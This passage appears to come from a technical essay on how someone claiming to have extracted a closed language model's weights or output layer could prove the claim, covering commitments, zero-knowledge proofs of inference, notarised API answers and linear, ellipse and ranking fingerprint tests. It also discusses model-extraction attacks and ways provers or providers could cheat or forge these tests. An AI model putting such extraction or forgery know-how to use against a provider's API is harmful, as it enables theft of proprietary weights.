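The length of w could also reveal h. On average, its squared length is the number of entries in W multiplied by their mean square, so someone who knows the vocabulary size and can guess the typical size of an entry can estimate h. The provider can prevent this by multiplying w by a secret factor and proving that the scaled vector is still a multiple of W · r. The factor does not affect the result, because the limit is a percentage.

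### Letting the provider compare the matrices

Carlini's team sent its matrix to OpenAI, and hiding W′ from the provider may not be worth much effort. A simpler protocol could therefore have the prover publicly commit to W′, then give the provider the matrix and the commitment's randomness. The provider would then have everything needed to open both commitments, and could prove to the public that their contents are within a given alignment error. It wouldn't have to publish w, so the proof wouldn't reduce the layer's secrecy.

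The weakness is that the provider learns the outcome before deciding whether to prove it. If the matrices match, it can refuse, and outsiders won't know why. In the random probe, the provider must answer without seeing W′. It might guess from its query logs that an attack had succeeded, but it can't check. The probe is therefore better when the two sides don't trust each other, even though it reveals more.

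Secure two-party computation avoids both problems by letting two parties calculate a result from their private data without showing that data to each other. In one common method, each party splits every secret number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 12 and −7 for 5, and gives one part to the other party. They calculate with these parts, exchanging messages whenever they multiply, and combine their shares of the result only at the end. The provider would enter W, the prover would enter W′, and both would learn whether the alignment error was below the limit.

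For babbage, comparing the whole matrices in this way would take more than 200 billion multiplications to find the best alignment, compared with about 100 million for one probe. The two sides could instead run a single probe inside the computation, which would keep w secret. Without seeing w, the prover could not choose a and would first have to convert W′ to perpendicular columns of length 1, which makes the residual easy to calculate. The protocol would have to check this conversion, because longer columns would make the residual look smaller than it is.

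Two-party computation can be faster than zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that a method based on secure computation verified one pass through Llama-2-7B about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method. However, the two methods provide different guarantees, and running a model is a different task from comparing two matrices.

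The main drawback is that the result convinces only the two participants. Either could later claim that the other had entered false data, and the two could invent the whole exchange together. To convince outsiders, both would have to prove that their inputs matched their public commitments. Each answer also reveals a little about W. A prover who could repeat the test with slightly different matrices might gradually improve a poor copy, so the provider should give only a yes or no and limit the number of attempts.

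### When the provider refuses or cheats

All of these protocols need the provider's cooperation. A refusal proves nothing, since a company might refuse for legal reasons or because it considers the claim a nuisance, but the rules can at least make refusals visible. For servers that decline to answer awkward requests, *Sable* suggests that clients count the refusals or send the random challenge only after the server has committed to responding. Before anyone draws r, a provider could likewise sign a promise to answer, and breaking that promise would look worse than declining from the start.

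The provider must also commit to its weights before it hears of the claim. Otherwise, it could commit to random numbers, and an honest prover would fail the test. It could also commit to a newer version of the model and say, truthfully, that the matrix doesn't match. Ideally, the commitment would date from the model's release.

Even an early commitment may be to the wrong file. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for laboratories to prove that they still have their old models, mentions the possibility that a laboratory registers a file of zeros. The provider's w would then be zero, and since every matrix can produce zero, every claim would pass a test with a fixed limit. The verifier must therefore reject a w of zero. A file of random numbers would instead make every claim fail. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that the commitment to the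 weights is correct, which is reasonable for a protocol about running an agreed model but leaves this problem open.

There are two ways to connect a commitment to the model customers use. An auditor can inspect the weights and certify the commitment, as *Proof of retention* recommends, or the provider can prove that particular API answers came from the committed weights. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge a provider to prove this for an answer they have already received. If customers choose their challenges at random, a provider that often serves a different model will probably be caught, so it would have to use the committed model for nearly all its traffic.

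A provider could still cheat by choosing among the many sets of weights that give the same outputs. Rotating W does no harm by itself, since a random r has no preferred direction. But a provider could enlarge some columns of W and cancel the change in the normalisation step just before it, which would make w depend mainly on those columns without changing the model's outputs. By also rotating W, the provider could emphasise the directions that are hardest to recover from the API, such as the weak ones in GPT-2 Small, and an honest prover might then fail. To prevent this, the verifier could require the provider to prove that W is in a standard form, for instance with the scale factors of the normalisation step all set to 1.

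The provider can answer a probe about an old model only if it still has the weights. *Proof of retention* estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, and proposes that laboratories regularly publish proofs that they still hold the registered file. A researcher with a claim about a retired model would then know whether the provider could still answer.

### Whether providers publish commitments today

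As of December 2026, no company with a closed model appears to publish a commitment to the weights it serves. Tang (2026) wrote in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* in August that frontier releases carry no identifier of this kind, so a model might change from one day to the next while keeping its name. Tang proposes including a hash in the model name of every deployed version. *Proof of retention* describes the necessary cryptography as mature but not yet adopted.

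Anthropic has come closest to committing to its weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, the company publicly pledged to develop a prototype that would make outputs attributable to a specific set of weights. In November 2026, Anthropic presented the prototype, FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it. A provider could make and use a commitment with FlashProve, but the prototype is not itself a commitment to Claude's weights.

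Other companies publish or check related information. Apple promised in 2024 to record the software images for its Private Cloud Compute servers in a public log that nobody can secretly alter (quoted in Willison 2024). Google's Private AI Compute checks its servers before trusting them, but Google compares them with "internal reference values" (technical brief quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*), which outsiders can't use. A signing project that Google (2025) announced helps people who already have a model's files verify its origin and integrity.

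Most work on public commitments concerns open models, where anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, lets customers check that a host is running the open model it advertises. *Sable* also has a registry publish the commitment with the model, but its current form is unsafe for closed models. Each proof reveals some of the underlying data, so a provider would end up publishing its weights. *Sable* plans to add the hiding commitment that closed models would require.

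Providers have little reason to commit to their weights for the benefit of people who attack their models. They may do so for customers and auditors who want to know which model they are using, and extraction claims could then rely on the same commitments. Until then, a prover can run a random probe only with a provider willing to make a commitment just for this purpose, and such a provider would probably also be willing to confirm the result privately.

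## Proving that a hidden model reproduces the provider's answers

Someone who claims to have recovered a whole model can prove in zero knowledge that a hidden model, fixed in advance, gives the same answers as the provider's API. This works with any provider that has an API, whereas a random probe needs a provider that has committed to its weights. Someone who holds only the output matrix can't produce this proof, because a single layer cannot answer a prompt.

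### The protocol

Nobody appears to have published this protocol as a whole. The closest work is by South and colleagues, who show how someone can prove that they have a hidden model that achieves a stated score on a benchmark. The version below replaces the benchmark's correct answers with the API's answers.

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the recovered parameters, along with the program that will run them.
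2. A public source of randomness picks n prompts from an agreed collection.
3. The verifier sends the prompts to the provider's API and records the answers.
4. The prover runs the committed model on the same prompts and proves in zero knowledge that it agrees with the API on at least k of them.

The simplest answer to compare is the single highest-scoring token. For a longer answer, the prover can feed the prompt and the API's whole reply through the model together and check at each position whether the model's highest-scoring token is the one the API returned. If the model generated its own reply instead, one different token early in the reply could change everything after it. The tokens of one reply are not independent evidence, so the statistics should count prompts rather than tokens.

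The program must also prevent the prover from choosing the answer. Suppose the committed model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the program picks "cat" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9. If the API answered "dog", a prover who controls the random number can set it to 0.95 and produce a valid proof that the model output "dog". With enough such choices, almost any model could reproduce almost any text. The program should therefore always take the token with the highest score.

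Only the commitment has to come before the prompts, so the proof can take days. South and colleagues recommend a similar delay for ordinary services, which can answer at once and supply the proof later. They also describe combining the proofs so that the verifier learns only the total score. Here, that would hide which prompts the copy got wrong.

### Why the answers alone prove nothing

Without the proof in step 4, someone with no model could pass by sending each prompt to the API and presenting the answer as their own. They would do better than an honest prover, whose copy may contain small errors. Harder prompts or a time limit would make little difference, because the API can quickly answer anything its customers ask.

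The prover closes this gap by proving that the committed parameters, run through the agreed program, give these answers. The program consists entirely of arithmetic, so it cannot contact the API. The prover can still look up the API's answers, but they help only if the committed parameters produce them, and the prover can no longer change those parameters. Knowledge soundness ensures that the prover has the parameters.

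There must also be too many possible prompts for the prover to query them all in advance and store the answers. Choosing twenty random words from a list of 1,000 gives 10⁶⁰ possible prompts, which rules this out.

A distilled imitation could still pass this test, because it is a real model that someone can commit to and run. Only the choice of prompts and the threshold k can rule it out.

### What 300 agreements establish

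Suppose the copy disagrees with the API on a share d of the prompts in the collection. If the draws are independent, it agrees on all 300 with probability

(1 − d)³⁰⁰.

A copy that disagrees with the provider's model on 1 percent of prompts has about a 4.9 percent chance of matching all 300 answers, and a copy that disagrees more often has a smaller chance. A perfect score therefore bounds the disagreement rate at about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If all n answers match, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. Three disagreements among 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6 percent.

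The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. Agreement on English questions establishes nothing about computer code.

It also assumes a single attempt. A copy that disagrees on 1 percent of prompts has about a 63 percent chance of agreeing on all 300 prompts at least once in 20 attempts. Retrying is especially easy if the prover derives the prompts from the commitment, as Google's team did with its secret circuits. After the first disagreement, the prover can change one parameter imperceptibly, commit again and get new prompts. Finding 300 agreements in a row this way would take about 1,900 API calls on average. If the rules required 3,000 agreements instead, the same copy would succeed about once in 10¹³ attempts.

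### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

Zero-knowledge proof systems handle calculations made up of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, which cryptographers call arithmetic circuits. Much of a neural network is easy to express this way, because matrix multiplication uses only those two operations. Fractions and non-linear functions take more work.

Fixed-point numbers deal with fractions. With a scale of 256, the weight 0.37 becomes 95 and the input 1.3 becomes 333. Their product is 31,635, which has a scale of 256 × 256, so the circuit has to divide it by 256. It can't divide directly, so the prover supplies a quotient of 123 and a remainder of 147. The circuit checks that

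31,635 = 256 × 123 + 147

and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. The result, 123/256, is about 0.480, while the exact product is 0.481. A large model makes billions of such roundings.

A polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications, can replace a non-linear function. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023), a system for proving ownership of neural networks, used a degree-nine polynomial for the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The polynomial is close to the sigmoid for small inputs, giving 0.872 instead of 0.881 at 2. But at 12 it gives about 3.9, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

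Lookup tables avoid this problem. The circuit contains a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair used in the calculation is in the table. Wang computes the exponentials in a softmax this way. To find e⁻¹·⁵, the circuit rewrites it as a power of two and splits the exponent:

e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 2^(−2.164) = 2^(−2) × 2^(−0.164).

The table only has to cover the fractional part, and it gives about 0.893 for that. Dividing by 4 gives 0.223, which is correct to three digits.

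Tables take a lot of computation when inputs vary widely, and transformers are known to produce a few extreme values. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) narrows the range by using symmetries of the network. Many sets of parameters give the same outputs, and it looks for one with smaller values going into the non-linear functions. An extractor could do the same, since any of these sets would pass a test on outputs. *TeleSparse* also removes some of the weights, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. An extractor should avoid this because it changes the answers.

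### Proofs that answer the owner's question

With ZKROWNN, the owner of a watermarked neural network can prove in zero knowledge that a suspect network derives from it. The owner first trains the network so that certain trigger images produce a particular pattern of average neuron outputs in one layer. A secret matrix turns these averages into a string of bits, the watermark. The proof's circuit runs the suspect network on the trigger images up to that layer, applies the matrix and compares the resulting bits with the watermark. The trigger images, the matrix and the watermark stay hidden, but the suspect network's weights are public.

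An extractor needs to hide the weights, as Bagad and colleagues do for their watermark detector in zkDL++. They also require a commitment to the detector's weights when the watermarking system is published, because someone who could choose the weights later could make a detector that finds the watermark in any image.

ZKROWNN has the same weakness if the prover is dishonest, but its security model assumes an honest prover. Suppose a layer's averages are 2 and 1, and each watermark bit is 1 if a weighted sum of them is positive and 0 otherwise. Weights of (1, 0) give a 1, and weights of (−1, 0) give a 0. The secret matrix holds these weights, so anyone who picks it after seeing a public network can read any watermark they like from that network. Requiring the owner to commit to the key before the suspect network appears would prevent this.

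Even a sound watermark test would not suit an extractor who wants to show a close match to the owner's model. The test is designed to detect whether a suspect model derives from the owner's, and the extractor can't run it without knowing the key. If the owner helped, the test would still be too lenient, because the watermark is meant to survive further training and pruning, so a heavily altered copy could pass.

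A correct extraction, however, could fail the watermark check because the recovered copy may list a layer's neurons in a different order. Suppose the owner's matrix subtracts the second average from the first. Averages of 2 and 1 give a positive number and a bit of 1, but if the neurons are swapped, the result is negative and the bit becomes 0. The owner would have to align the neurons before looking for the watermark, and could then compare the weights directly.

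### What the proofs cost

Sheybani and colleagues needed as little as 11 seconds to prove a watermark. But their networks were small, and in both complete examples the circuit ran only as far as the first hidden layer, whereas proving a language model's answer requires running every layer.

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, could prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured it on Llama-2-7B at 388 seconds. A year later, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, presented a system that proves the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to *Sable*. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately. The proofs stay the same size as the layers get wider, so their length gives away nothing about the model's design.

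Wang built a circuit for DeepSeek-V3 but timed only some of its components. Proving one matrix product for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days. The prover spent about 95 percent of that time on the weight matrix, and can reuse that part of the proof.

Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. *Sable* proves a pass through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. According to *Sable*, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. That is about 221 seconds per batch, or 9 seconds per text.

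| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKROWNN (2023) | watermark in a small public network | from 11 s | 128 bytes | from 1 ms |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkDL++ (2025) | hidden watermark detector with 9 convolutional layers | 5.4 min | – | – |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | one matrix product from a 671-billion-parameter model | 57 h | 32–36 kB | 0.3 s |
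| NanoZK (2026) | one feed-forward block, up to 768 wide | 6.3 s | 3.2–3.7 kB | – |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 9 s in a batch | 18.8 MB | – |

The times come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they are only roughly comparable. Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights. Three hundred proofs would reveal much less, but a prover who has promised to release nothing should not use Sable in its present form.

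FlashProve suits the extractor's task because, by default, each proof checks one token, the model's first choice after a given text, which is all the protocol needs. At the reported speed, 300 prompts would take 13 batches and about 48 minutes on one processor, and the proofs would total 5.6 gigabytes, so a single test of this size no longer looks computationally demanding. This estimate assumes the recovered model has the same design as Llama 4 Maverick. A different design would need a new circuit.

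Methods that check only part of the computation need less computation themselves, but they are a poor substitute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that checks a few paths through the network, and verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights along those paths, so the prover would be publishing stolen parameters.

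*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the weights hidden and checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation. Under its default setting, a provider could get almost half the computation wrong and still pass. Song accepts this because a provider that cheats to save money has to skip a lot of work. But an extractor who has the wrong model and knows the API's answer could falsify just one late block to steer the output towards that answer. Random checks would probably miss this, so an extraction proof has to cover every step.

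### Why a correct copy can disagree

Even someone with the provider's exact parameters probably couldn't score 300 out of 300, because the circuit runs a whole-number version of the model while the provider runs the original. When *Sable* compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on Wikipedia text, their top predictions differed at 13.7 percent of positions. For FlashProve, the figure was 6.8 percent on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. At a rate of 6.8 percent, a correct copy would match the provider on all 300 prompts less than once in a billion attempts.

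The provider's answers also vary. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.01. *Sable* notes that the order can change with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The number format has a larger effect. In *Sable*'s tests, a common 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the 16-bit original at 4.5 percent of positions, so a provider that switches formats changes some of its answers without changing the model.

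The threshold k must therefore allow for some disagreement from a correct copy. Suppose a correct copy agrees on 93 percent of prompts and the best imitation on 85 percent. With 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 895, the correct copy would fail less than once in 10,000 tests, and the imitation would pass less than once in 10,000. The 85 percent is illustrative, and the parties would have to measure the real figure. It could be high on ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict. Qwen2.5-32B's top prediction was the actual next token at 62 percent of positions in the Wikipedia text.

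The circuit could also accept the API's token if its score is within a small margin of the highest. FlashProve has an optional check on whole replies that is looser than requiring the highest-scoring token. A margin would allow for near-ties, but it would also make it easier for imitations to pass. Alternatively, the verifier could send each prompt to the API several times and drop the prompts whose answers vary. The bound would then apply only to prompts that the provider answers consistently. The verifier has to choose which prompts to drop, because a prover could discard the ones that the copy got wrong.

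Some APIs don't let customers turn off random sampling, which makes first choices unsuitable for comparison. The prover could instead prove how much probability the committed model gives to the tokens that the API returned. If the provider's model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a correct copy gives the returned token an average log-probability of

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61.

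A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. On average, no model can score higher than one that gives the correct probabilities, so a high enough score over many prompts is evidence of a match. No published work has tested this suggested variant.

Song notes that a provider may add hidden instructions to each prompt and have the model reason in text that customers never see, which poses a harder problem. A copy without the same instructions may answer differently even if every parameter is right. The copy also has to generate its own hidden reasoning, where one different token can change the answer. The test works best on an API that passes prompts to the model unchanged and returns everything the model writes.

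### Showing that the answers came from the API

A verifier who queries the API directly knows where the answers came from, but everyone else has to take the verifier's word for it. If the prover collects the answers, even the verifier needs assurance that they came from the provider, because a dishonest prover could run any model and present its answers as the provider's, and the hidden model's answers would then all match.

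A recording of the web session doesn't prove that the provider gave the recorded answers. At the start of an encrypted session, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the server and customer agree on secret keys. Each later message carries a tag computed with one of these keys, which shows that the sender had the key. Because the customer also has the key, they can write a false answer and give it a valid tag.

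Provider signatures would be the simplest solution. The provider would sign each answer together with the prompt, the model's name and the time, using a private key that no customer has. Anyone could check the signature years later. Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the provider, which is the party suspected of swapping the model. This objection is weaker for extraction claims, since the provider has no reason to help the prover. But the provider might give false answers to make the test fail. The verifier can make this difficult by mixing a secret number into the public randomness, so that the provider can't recognise the test prompts. The verifier should commit to that number beforehand and reveal it once the answers are in.

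DECO, a protocol that Zhang, Maram and colleagues published in 2020, needs no help from the provider. The prover and the verifier jointly act as the customer, and each holds only a share of the key that authenticates messages, so neither can forge a server message on its own. The prover commits to the encrypted answer before the verifier hands over its share. After that, the prover can read the answer but can't change it. The prover can reveal the prompt and the answer while keeping the account's password hidden.

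The open-source project TLSNotary works on the same principle. A third party called a notary can take the verifier's place and sign a statement about the session that others can check later.

Both methods rely on the web's certificate system to identify the provider. Both also require that the verifier or notary not collude with the prover, because the two together hold the whole key and could invent any answer. Using several notaries limits the damage a dishonest one can do. If three notaries handle 100 prompts each and one is dishonest, the 200 agreements from the other two still bound the disagreement rate at about 1.5 percent.

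If a provider proved its own inference with a system like FlashProve, there would be no need for a notary, because each answer would come with evidence that a committed model produced it. But a provider that had committed to a model could also answer a random probe.

None of this works once the provider has retired the model, unless someone saved answers in advance. Because the prompts only have to be new to the prover, an auditor could collect authenticated answers while a model is in service, keep them secret, and use them to test a claim years later. Each set could test only one claim, because the test reveals the prompts.

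## Testing hidden weights against the geometry of API outputs

Someone who has recovered only the output matrix W can't run the model, but they can show that the API's outputs fit the matrix. A model's last layer limits which sets of scores it can produce, and researchers have turned these limits into three tests. Each needs only the output layer and some API outputs, not the prompt, so hidden instructions or reasoning don't interfere. But the two stricter tests require more exact knowledge of the last layer than the 2024 attack provided, and they are better at catching someone with leaked weights than at confirming a claim of extraction.

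### The linear test

Every logit vector lies in the column space of W. In the earlier toy model, whose logits are (a, b, a + b, 2a − b), the output (1, 2, 3, 0) is possible and (1, 2, 3, 4) is not. To test a real output s, the verifier finds the vector x that brings W · x as close as possible to s, and measures the distance that remains:

d = ‖s − W · x‖.

Logprobs differ from logits by an unknown constant, so for logprobs the verifier adds a column of ones to W.

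Yang and Wu proposed this test in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) to help owners recognise a stolen model behind someone else's API. They compared the output matrix of Google's open model Gemma with 300 outputs from each suspect model. On average, Gemma's own logits were 8 × 10⁻⁵ away from the matrix's column space, and those of its successor, Gemma-2, were 5.5 × 10⁵ away. The second figure is probably a squared distance, because otherwise the typical logit would be off by more than 1,000. The test can also distinguish versions of one model. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found that an output from the small open model Pythia-70M at training step 120,000 fitted the column space of that version but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

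Anyone who ran the 2024 attack could pass a linear test with a suitable tolerance, because the recovered matrix W · G has the same column space as W. If real outputs behaved like the random probes described earlier, a matrix as accurate as the one recovered from babbage would leave about 0.1 percent of an output's squared length unexplained. But common tokens tend to score high after almost any prompt, so an inaccurate matrix could explain much of an output just by capturing that pattern. The verifier can remove most of the pattern by testing the difference between two outputs, which also lies in the column space.

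The verifier needs more than h logprobs from a single prompt. A matrix with h columns can usually match any h numbers exactly, so 20 logprobs can't test a matrix from a model whose hidden dimension is in the thousands. With 2h tokens, an unrelated matrix would leave about half of the squared length unexplained, which is easy to distinguish from 0.1 percent. Combining short outputs from many prompts doesn't help, because each prompt has its own hidden vector and so adds h unknowns.

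### What a linear match establishes

A prover can pass the linear test without calculating anything that resembles a weight matrix. Someone who saved 2,048 linearly independent, complete outputs from babbage could use them as the columns of a matrix with the right column space. That matrix would equal W multiplied by an unknown 2,048 × 2,048 matrix G, which is all that the 2024 attack recovered. Passing therefore shows that the prover knows the output layer up to G, or equivalently that they have enough of the API's outputs to determine the column space that contains all the others.

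In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described the linear pattern as easy to forge, because an attacker can learn it from the API and then invent outputs that fit. This is a serious weakness for proving which model produced an output, but it doesn't undermine an extraction claim, because the forger would first have to carry out the extraction.

A greater danger is that the provider's last layer may already be public. Yang and Wu fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which adds a small correction to selected weight matrices. When they changed only the attention layers, the distance from Gemma's column space stayed at about 10⁻⁴. If a provider adapted an open model this way, anyone could pass the test by committing to the open model's output matrix. As with the random probe, the verifier should therefore try the output matrices of public models first.

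Changing the last layer made the distance as large as it was for Gemma-2, but the two models were still easy to tell apart. In 300 outputs from the fine-tuned models, Yang and Wu counted only 11 to 22 dimensions outside Gemma's column space, compared with 300 for Gemma-2. A verifier who suspects that the provider adapted a public model can make the same count.

### The ellipse test

Normalisation further restricts the outputs to an ellipsoid within the column space. Suppose the toy model's hidden vector (a, b) always has length 1. Then (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4) is a possible output, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The vector (1, 1, 2, 1) is in the column space but is not a possible output, because it would need a hidden vector of length 1.41.

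Real models also multiply each entry of the normalised vector by a learned factor γ and add a learned offset β before applying W, which changes the ellipsoid's shape and position. Finlayson and colleagues test whether logprobs ℓ lie on it by reversing the steps:

distance = | ‖(W⁺ · ℓ − β) / γ‖ − 1 |.

Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, used to recover the hidden vector, and the division is entry by entry. The verifier first subtracts the average from ℓ and from each column of W to remove the unknown constant in the logprobs. A genuine output has a distance close to zero.

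The researchers tried this on outputs from four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss. Before each comparison, they moved one model's outputs into the column space of another, changing the probabilities of shared tokens as little as possible. The altered outputs would therefore have passed the other model's linear test, but they still failed its ellipse test. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test even separated the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

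### What it costs to find the ellipsoid

An ellipsoid in k dimensions has k(k + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each complete output supplies one equation. For models that use LayerNorm, a common kind of normalisation, k is h − 1. The counts below follow this formula, and the prices are based on OpenAI's rates in September 2025.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
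| Pythia-70M | 512 | 131,327 | – |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most about 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16.5 million |

The cost grows slightly faster than the cube of h. If gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension is really 4,096, the price would be about $103,000.

Calculating the ellipsoid from the API outputs is harder than paying for the outputs. Finlayson and colleagues did it accurately for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. But the time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, h, so the calculation would take about 17 million times as long in 4,096 dimensions as in 256, the most they timed. They roughly extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. Memory is also an obstacle. With h = 4,096, there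 are about 8.4 million equations in as many unknowns, and storing them as 64-bit numbers would take about 560 terabytes.

The researchers could not rule out a shortcut that avoids this calculation. Unless someone finds one, a person who passes the ellipse test for a model as wide as gpt-3.5-turbo most likely got the weights from a leak. An honest extractor who ran only the 2024 attack would fail the test, because that attack recovers the column space but not the ellipsoid.

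### The ranking test

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test that needs only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. The toy model shows why the order carries information. Its first logit is always the average of the second and the fourth, since (b + 2a − b)/2 = a. The first token therefore ranks between those two, and only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur.

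In larger models, only a tiny share of the conceivable token rankings are possible. A matrix with 32,000 tokens and 400 columns allows about 4 × 10²⁶⁰⁸ rankings out of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹. A ranking that one model produces is therefore almost certainly impossible for an unrelated model.

To check a ranking, the verifier looks for a hidden vector x that puts the tokens in the right order:

W₁ · x > W₂ · x > W₃ · x > …,

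where W₁ is the row of W for the top-ranked token, W₂ the row for the next, and so on. Each inequality is linear in x, so a standard method called linear programming can find a solution or show that none exists. If the API reveals only the top k tokens, the verifier requires those k to be in order and the last of them to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

The researchers took 100 rankings from a late training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, which has 50,304 tokens and a hidden dimension of 512. For each ranking, they searched for the smallest k at which a different matrix could not produce the order of the top k tokens. A random matrix failed before k reached 100, and the model's own final checkpoint failed later but before 512. The only other model to get past 512 was a copy given one more training step, which changed no weight by more than 1.22 × 10⁻⁴. But even that copy could not produce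 any of the complete rankings.

Larger models need longer rankings. For Olmo 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the researchers compared one ranking with the output matrix of the model's instruction-tuned version. At k = 2,481, that matrix could no longer produce the ranking. Each check took two to three minutes with a commercial solver, and the whole search took about half an hour.

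### Leaked files and extracted copies

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the test on files that someone claims are a private model's leaked weights. An investigator would get a handful of rankings from the provider's API and check whether the leaked output matrix can produce them. If it can't, the file doesn't contain the true weights. If it can, the leaker must have had access to the true weights.

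A genuine leak could still fail the ranking test if the leaker had quantised the weights, because storing them at lower precision also completely changes which rankings are possible. The leaked miqu model was quantised, so it would probably have failed against the rankings of Mistral's full-precision original. A failed test therefore rules out an exact copy of the output layer, but not a slightly altered one.

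Small errors in extracted copies cause the same problem. The unknown matrix G does not, since W · G allows exactly the same rankings as W. The matrices recovered from ada and babbage had typical errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, several times the largest change in Pythia's extra training step. The comparison is rough because different models have weights of different sizes, but it implies that the recovered matrices would probably fail on complete rankings even though the extraction succeeded. Nobody appears to have tested this.

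A test on the top h tokens might be fairer. On Pythia, it would have accepted the copy with one extra training step and rejected every other model. It is unknown whether the test would accept a matrix recovered from logprobs.

Complete rankings can be unreliable even for someone with the exact weights. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 different values, so an API that computes Olmo 3's logits in 16 bits must give some of its 100,352 tokens identical scores. The order of tied tokens then does not depend on W. A verifier should use shorter rankings and, if the API reveals which tokens are nearly tied, ignore the order among them.

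### How hard it is to forge a ranking test

A forger who has some of a model's rankings would want to construct a matrix that allows them all. Finlayson and colleagues proved that finding such a matrix is ∃ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Every problem in NP can be reduced to this decision problem.

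The proof uses two-column matrices, whose rows are points on a plane. The points can be listed in order along any direction. As that direction turns through half a circle, neighbouring points swap places one pair at a time until the list is reversed. For three points, the lists might be ABC, ACB, CAB and CBA. Some sequences of lists follow these rules but don't correspond to any arrangement of points, and the smallest example has five points. Mathematicians already knew that deciding whether a sequence has a matching arrangement is ∃ℝ-hard. A fast way to fit a matrix to rankings would also settle that question, because the rows of the matrix would be the points.

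One experiment used gradient descent to fit a new matrix to rankings generated from a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns. Three of five attempts succeeded with 48 rankings, but attempts with more than 50 generally failed. The three successful matrices were then each tested on 2,000 new rankings and could produce none of them.

The theorem offers weaker protection than the word "unforgeable" in the paper's title implies. It shows that no fast forgery method works in every case, unless standard assumptions about computation are wrong. But forgery might be easier for the matrices in real models than in the worst case, and the researchers know of no result on how hard the problem is on average. Cryptographic systems need problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. The theorem also applies only when the forger sees nothing but rankings. If an API returns precise logprobs,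 an attacker can estimate the column space directly.

Another gap is that a forger might not need the last layer's parameters, or an equivalent set, to invent a single output that fits. The results for this test and the ellipse test concern only how hard it is to recover those parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues describe whether such a forgery is possible without them as an open question for both tests. This matters if the prover supplies a saved log and offers the fit as evidence that the log is genuine, but not if the verifier gets the outputs directly from the API.

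For saved logs, the 2025 paper proposed a system in which a trusted third party holds the ellipsoid. The third party could check whether logprobs came from the model without having the rest of its weights. Finlayson and colleagues compare the system to a message authentication code, a shared-key tag used in web sessions. As with those tags, anyone who can check outputs can also forge them. The check also applies to one token at a time, so someone could splice genuine outputs into a conversation that never took place. Splicing doesn't affect a linear test, because the test doesn't use the prompts.

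### Zero-knowledge versions

With all three tests, a verifier who has the matrix can run the check directly. A prover who wants to keep the matrix secret would need a zero-knowledge version. Nobody appears to have published one, but for the linear test it could work like this:

1. The prover commits to the recovered matrix W′. The rules limit its number of columns.
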